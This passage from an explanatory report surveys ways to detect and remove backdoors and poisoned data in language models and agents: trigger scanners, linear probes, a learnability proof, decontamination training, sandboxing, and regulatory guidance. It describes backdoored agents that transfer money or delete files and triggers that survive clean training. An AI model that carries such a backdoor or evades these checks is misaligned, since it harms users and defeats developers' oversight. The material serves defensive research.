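Adding more questions to a benchmark hardly helps it detect a planted trigger. If a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary requests, a benchmark of 10,000 questions would have only about a 1 percent chance of including it, and one changed answer would move the score by 0.01 percentage points. A rare string that the attacker invented would probably never appear.

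Behavioural tests can find more if the tester knows what to look for. A company could put its own name, products and file paths into test requests and watch for unexpected commands. To find planted claims that don't need a trigger, it could ask about contested subjects and compare the answers with an earlier model's. Testing more subjects takes more work, and a pass covers only what the tester thought to include.

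### Searching for an unknown trigger

The most practical tool for finding triggers so far comes from Microsoft. In Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company presented research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner works in three steps:

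1. It tries to make the model reproduce poisoned text that it memorised in training.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
3. It ranks those strings by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the others.

In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft describes the false-positive rate as low, but 13 models are too few to establish that. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 13. The tested scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and it needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a private commercial model.

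A search can also come close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a 7-billion-parameter model whose trigger referred to deployment. The method ranked several phrases about deployment highest, but none set off the backdoor. Those phrases would still give an investigator a good idea of where to look next.

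*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful answers, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. Such a backdoor is easier to discover but harder to block, because a list of forbidden strings would have to include every alternative. However, an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact triggers, and training on clean data had a similar effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

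A developer can also try to detect when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In tests on models with planted backdoors, the probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, even when their training examples didn't contain the trigger. The developer would have to run the probe on every request, and these results may not hold for a backdoor that someone has tried to hide.

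### How many examples a defender needs

If the trigger is a general rule, such as any request in a formal style, blocking individual requests is futile because the attacker can always write another that fits the rule. The defender has to work out the rule itself. An attacker might try to prevent this with a rule that works like a digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that poisoning can't install such a rule.

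The proof treats the attack itself as a way of learning the rule:

1. The attacker trains a model on examples labelled according to whether they satisfy the rule.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model also responds correctly to new inputs, so it has learned the rule from those examples.
3. A defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and use the resulting model as a detector.

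*labelled examples the defender needs ≤ labelled examples the attacker used*

The detector is about as accurate as the backdoor. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the defender can't reconstruct it, but the attacker can't install it either.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the rule depended on the number in one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defenders' detectors reached 85 to 93 percent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, both sides stayed at about 50 percent, no better than chance. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

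The proof assumes the defender has correctly labelled, representative examples and full access to the model. Kaneko suggests getting the examples from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident. Getting them is the hard part in practice. A developer who can label 250 poisoned documents in its training data has already found the poison and can simply remove it.

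Kaneko tested whether a defender could do without the attacker's labels by using an existing trigger-search method to suggest inputs, then labelling them by the model's response. This worked as well as true labels when the trigger was one string or a pair of strings. When the trigger required three to eight strings together, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and when it required ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

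The theorem is about reconstructing a rule, so it doesn't provide a way to detect or remove a backdoor. The experiments used fine-tuning, which takes little compute to repeat. Repeating the attacker's training after a pretraining attack could take as much compute as the original run, although a detector that needs less might work. The theorem also doesn't cover an insider who edits the weights directly, or planted claims that need no trigger.

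### Does only full retraining work?

Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a poisoned model "may require retraining models from scratch", but their own results show that other repairs can work. Ordinary clean fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference they had planted in their largest model. Clean training isn't dependable, though, since Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor survived it.

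Training aimed at removing a backdoor works better. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated their German backdoor this way, but they knew the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

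The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter agent with backdoors that made it take actions such as transferring money or deleting files. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56 percent of the original ones. (By the paper's count, 44 survived in some form, which would put the erased share at 62 percent.) In 19 cases the attacker's trigger survived but now set off the defender's planted action, so a defender who stopped halfway could leave a new danger.

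Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of what was left. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor then worked less than 5 percent of the time. One version of the method lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks by four percentage points. The first step worked less well on backdoors planted in groups of two to four, erasing only about 36 percent of them, but unlearning still removed 19 of 21.

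These results come from one model, and the researchers planted the backdoors through fine-tuning. A backdoor learned in pretraining might respond differently. The defenders' triggers also came from the same short list of types as the attackers', such as place names and languages. One repaired model behaved normally, but the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in its internal activity.

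Planted facts can also be hard to correct. Tian and Rizoiu found that corrective training fixed their models' direct answers but not always their decisions. Overall, the evidence suggests that further training can remove many planted behaviours, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger or the planted claim can't be sure the training has worked.

Retraining gives more certainty only if the developer removes the poison first, because a new model trained on the same data will learn the same thing. Restarting from a copy saved partway through training may reduce the amount of retraining. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly, a copy from a quarter of the way through would have been trained on about 60 of them, too few to produce a reliable gibberish backdoor in the published tests. The developer would still have to repeat the other three quarters of the run.

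### Correcting a page and correcting a model

| | Planted page in live search | Planted content in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest fix | Remove the page from results or block its domain | Add an instruction or a filter on answers |
| Time to take effect | Immediate if the search service also drops stored copies | Immediate for the wording it covers |
| What remains | Copies on other sites | Everything the model learned |
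| More lasting fix | Accurate pages that outrank the false ones | Targeted training, or retraining on cleaned data |
| How to check | Ask the question again | Test many wordings, or find the trigger |

False claims from web pages can be corrected faster than those in a model's weights, and the corrections are easier to check. An investigator can follow a citation to the page and see whether the answer changes once the page is removed. A false claim in the weights has no citation to follow, and an instruction that suppresses one wording of it may not affect another. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers may also keep using the poisoned version after its developer releases a corrected one.

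### Limiting what a poisoned agent can do

Since no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. The operator can keep the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require human approval for risky commands. A separate classifier can screen each command. These measures work whatever the trigger is, which matters most when the trigger is an ordinary file path that the operator can't remove without breaking the task.

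Banning an agent from downloading and running programs would also stop useful work, because many legitimate installation instructions tell users to do this. Frequent requests for approval slow the agent down, and people may start approving them without reading. Neither measure helps against a chatbot that gives a false answer, because there is no command to block.

### What developers and public bodies say they do

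Microsoft argued in a February 2026 announcement that language models need protection against tampering from development through deployment. Outsiders can test its scanning method on open-weight models, but the method scans finished models, so it isn't evidence of how Microsoft screens its own training data.

The Allen Institute for AI allows much closer inspection. It has published Olmo 3's data and code, so anyone can search for a suspicious passage or rerun the filters. Graf and colleagues point out that this openness also helps attackers, but nobody has measured how much.

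In May 2025, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published the guidance *AI Data Security*. It covers the expired-domain attack and edits timed to come before a snapshot, and recommends hashes, digital signatures and records of where data came from. The guidance is voluntary, and a developer can follow it without publishing anything outsiders could check.

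The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate. In its 2025 template for general-purpose models, the European Commission asks developers to publish a summary of their training data. For crawled text, larger companies have to list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content they took. An assessor could use the list to check whether a developer relied on a major site that accepts public posts. The list wouldn't show which pages the developer kept or whether a particular comment survived the filters, and it would probably omit a small site set up to plant text.
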